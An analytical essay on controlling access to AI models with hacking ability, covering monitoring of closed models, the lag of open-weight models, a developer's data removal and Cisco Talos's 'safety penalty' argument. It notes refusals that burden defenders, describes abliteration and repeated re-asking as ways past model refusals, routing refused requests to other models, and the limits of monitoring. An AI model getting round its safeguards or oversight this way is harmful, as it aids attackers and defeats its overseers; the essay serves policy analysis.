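Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, set out the theory behind controlling access to AI models in *Structured Access* (2022). Until then, AI researchers had mostly debated whether a laboratory should release a model's code and weights or keep them secret. Shevlane argued that a model is also a tool, and that a developer can let people use it without giving them a copy.

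To control access to a model, the developer has to limit how people use it and stop them from removing those limits by altering or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane concluded that developers can do both better with an online service than with software that runs on the user's own machine.

Metasploit's developers don't try to control who gets the program or what people use it for. Fortra vets the buyers of Cobalt Strike, but each buyer receives a copy of the program, which is how criminals were able to crack it. Users of a closed AI model can't alter it unless somebody steals the weights, although a rival can copy some of its ability by training another model on its outputs (distillation). Limiting what people use a model for is harder than limiting who can use it, because a request like "fix this code" can serve either defense or attack.

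### What monitoring has caught

The best-documented success of monitoring is against GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign that relied on Claude Code. Anthropic says it noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent about ten days working out its extent, banned the accounts and notified victims. The developers of the ordinary testing tools that the group also ran had no way of knowing that it was using them. Monitoring ended the group's use of the model, but only after some break-ins had succeeded.

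AI companies also publish reports on the misuse they find, which can warn defenders in a way that no scanner's author has ever been able to. The reports that Happe and colleagues reviewed describe state-backed groups using the models to write malware and backdoors, study their targets' defences, and apply for jobs at companies they wanted to infiltrate. In June 2025, about a year before the JadePuffer ransomware operation, OpenAI reported that attackers were starting to research penetration testing with language models.

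These reports can't show how much misuse the companies miss. They may also look more reassuring as attackers leave. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, writes that state-sponsored groups banned from the leading models moved their research to models on their own machines. Such a ban takes the best model away from the group, but the maker can no longer see what the group is doing.

### Models that anyone can download

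*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights can never again monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. The model still refuses what it was trained to refuse, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away or strip out the safety training with a technique called abliteration.

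Attackers often won't need to remove a model's safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but it complied when the testers asked a few more times. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

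An open-weight model is still harder to run than nmap, which runs on any laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter took up only half a byte, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so running them takes a lot of expensive chips. Most people would have to rent these chips from a company that could in principle watch for abuse, but a government's hackers can buy their own.

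Those who do rent pay little. AISI estimated that one long attempt on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### How many months behind?

Anyone can run an open-weight model without supervision, so restricting a closed model keeps an ability from attackers only until an open-weight model has it too. Several groups have estimated how long that takes.

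*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the general lag. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as high on a combined index of tests and the release of the open-weight model's weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on 4 November 2026. Its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so by then the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag is therefore shortest when it is measured on the day an open-weight model is released.

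Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a longer lag on tests with private questions than on tests with public ones. Open-weight models may do better on public tests because the questions, or similar ones, get into their training data.

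AISI compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with that of earlier closed models. On short tasks it did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but in simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, but rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

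| What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| General ability, private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, models from early to mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
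| Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |

These figures may not apply to the strongest hacking models. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jumps.

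In late July 2026, more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models at exploiting known software flaws. British and American testers gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. Counting partial credit, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder gives the leading American models' average as 76%. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which the best models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

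On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, so an open-weight model could now occasionally take over a small and poorly defended company network by itself. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from Irregular, also reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but had no verified success on Irregular's hardest set of challenges.

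The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak scores. If Moonshot trained the model partly on the answers of American models, and those models refuse hacking requests, Kimi K3 would have learned less about hacking than about other subjects. This is a hypothesis, but if it is right, refusals by closed models also slow the progress of open-weight models in hacking.

### What a delay buys

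Suppose a maker gives a new model only to defenders, and an open-weight model with the same hacking ability appears L months later. Defenders need P months to find the flaws, write patches and install them on most exposed systems. If everyone got the model at once, attackers could use it against unpatched systems for P months. With the delay, they have P − L months, or none if P is smaller than L.

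Suppose L is four months and P is two months, as it might be for a browser that updates itself. Defenders finish patching before attackers catch up, so the delay prevents the whole two months of exposure. Restricting the model for the other two months prevents no further exposure to those flaws, but it still inconveniences everyone without access.

The clinics' booking program, which each clinic has to update itself, might have a P of 12 months. The delay then reduces the period of exposure from 12 months to eight. If clinics patch at a steady rate, a third of them are safe when attackers get their model, and the average clinic is exposed for 2.7 months instead of the six it would be without the delay. This is a large improvement if attackers spread their work out. If they attack every vulnerable clinic in the first week, two-thirds of the clinics will still be unpatched, and the average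 exposure won't matter.

Real values of P vary at least this much. Kenna recorded repair times for Google and Microsoft products that were well under any of the estimated lags. Repair times for Linux and SAP products were so long that a four-month lead would have covered only a small part of the work.

It is also no longer safe to assume, as the example does, that attackers learn nothing from the patches. According to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 wrote working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For a flaw whose fix is public, L can therefore be zero. A restriction gives Mozilla time to find a flaw and write the fix in private, but it does little to protect a clinic that is slow to install a patch.

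Defenders also have to be able to use the lead. Defenders outside the organisations that Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview benefited from the first six months only if a chosen organisation repaired software they ran.

### Removing hacking from the training data

Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit what the model could do. Filters and account bans would not work after the release, so the company changed the training instead.

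According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as Linux, with the usual defences switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run its own code on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

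| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. A model that is good at programming in general can apparently work out most of what it needs to write an exploit. Kimi K3.1 Pro also started from Kimi K3, so it kept whatever that model had learned about security.

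Attackers could in any case choose DeepSeek's open-weight model, which scored higher. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing open-weight models beyond what closed models can already do, and it says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The figures come from Moonshot's own test, but few companies would publish a comparison showing that their safety measure had such a modest effect.

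Removing hacking knowledge from a model should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because someone has to supply the knowledge again. But it also makes the model worse for penetration testers, and the developer has no equivalent of Red Team Access to offer them. People with the weights can also train the model further on hacking, which Saxe expects attackers to do.

### Wide access with monitoring

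Saxe draws the opposite conclusion from the short lag. He argues that attackers already have capable open-weight models and are unlikely to rely on closed ones, where dedicated teams can watch and block them. He would therefore give defenders wide access to the best closed models and depend on monitoring to deal with abuse. Defenders outnumber attackers, own far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it.

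GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group, used a closed model for a major operation, which contradicts part of Saxe's argument. The groups that Talos describes fit the argument better, but they left the closed models after being banned, so they had evidently preferred those models until then.

Monitoring would also have to be fast. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in on AISI's hardest test network took little more than five hours, while Anthropic spent ten days investigating GTG-1002. A person reviewing suspicious accounts the next morning would be too late, so software would have to stop the attack while it was under way. That software would make some of the same mistakes as today's cyber classifiers, including blocking defenders' work.

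Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that attackers would use them, but he worries more that democracies will otherwise run much of their computing on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls. He does not estimate either risk. In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a defender who wants the strongest model on a private machine has to use a Chinese one.

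He thinks that stopping the spread of these abilities would require more cooperation between the United States and China than is achievable. This is a good argument against trying to keep the abilities from attackers permanently, but a developer can hold back its own model for a few months without China's agreement.

### Do refusals burden only defenders?

Cisco Talos calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty", and says attackers avoid it by picking a model that does not refuse. It argues that the penalty was worth accepting when closed models were far ahead, but that open-weight models have since mostly caught up.

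The evidence from mid-2026 supports only part of this. An attacker who switched from a leading American model to Kimi K3 lost the ability to finish about half of the V8 exploits. This loss matters, but only for work that needs the best model, which writing a phishing message or an exploit for an old flaw does not. Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably reduced the loss.

Defenders can switch to an open-weight model too, as Hugging Face did during its breach. Talos points out that hosting such models is Hugging Face's business and that most organisations could not have done the same. It suggests several ways for them to prepare. A security team can run a model on its own machines or rent capacity from a company that adds no refusals of its own. It can also keep using a closed model and set up software that sends any refused request to an open-weight one. Organisations in the same industry could share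 the cost of a model, which might suit clinics, though they would all need it at once after an attack on the whole industry.

This kind of fallback helps most with reading malware and investigating break-ins, where an older model is usually good enough. It would not have found the flaws that Mozilla fixed with early access to Mythos Preview.

Supporters of restriction want to protect that early access. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people with the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A four-month lead is useful if defenders spend it on systems they can repair before it ends. Talos's complaint is strongest where defenders cannot use the lead, because a security team whose requests are refused gets neither early repairs nor help with an ongoing attack. Talos advises teams to start recording how often this happens.
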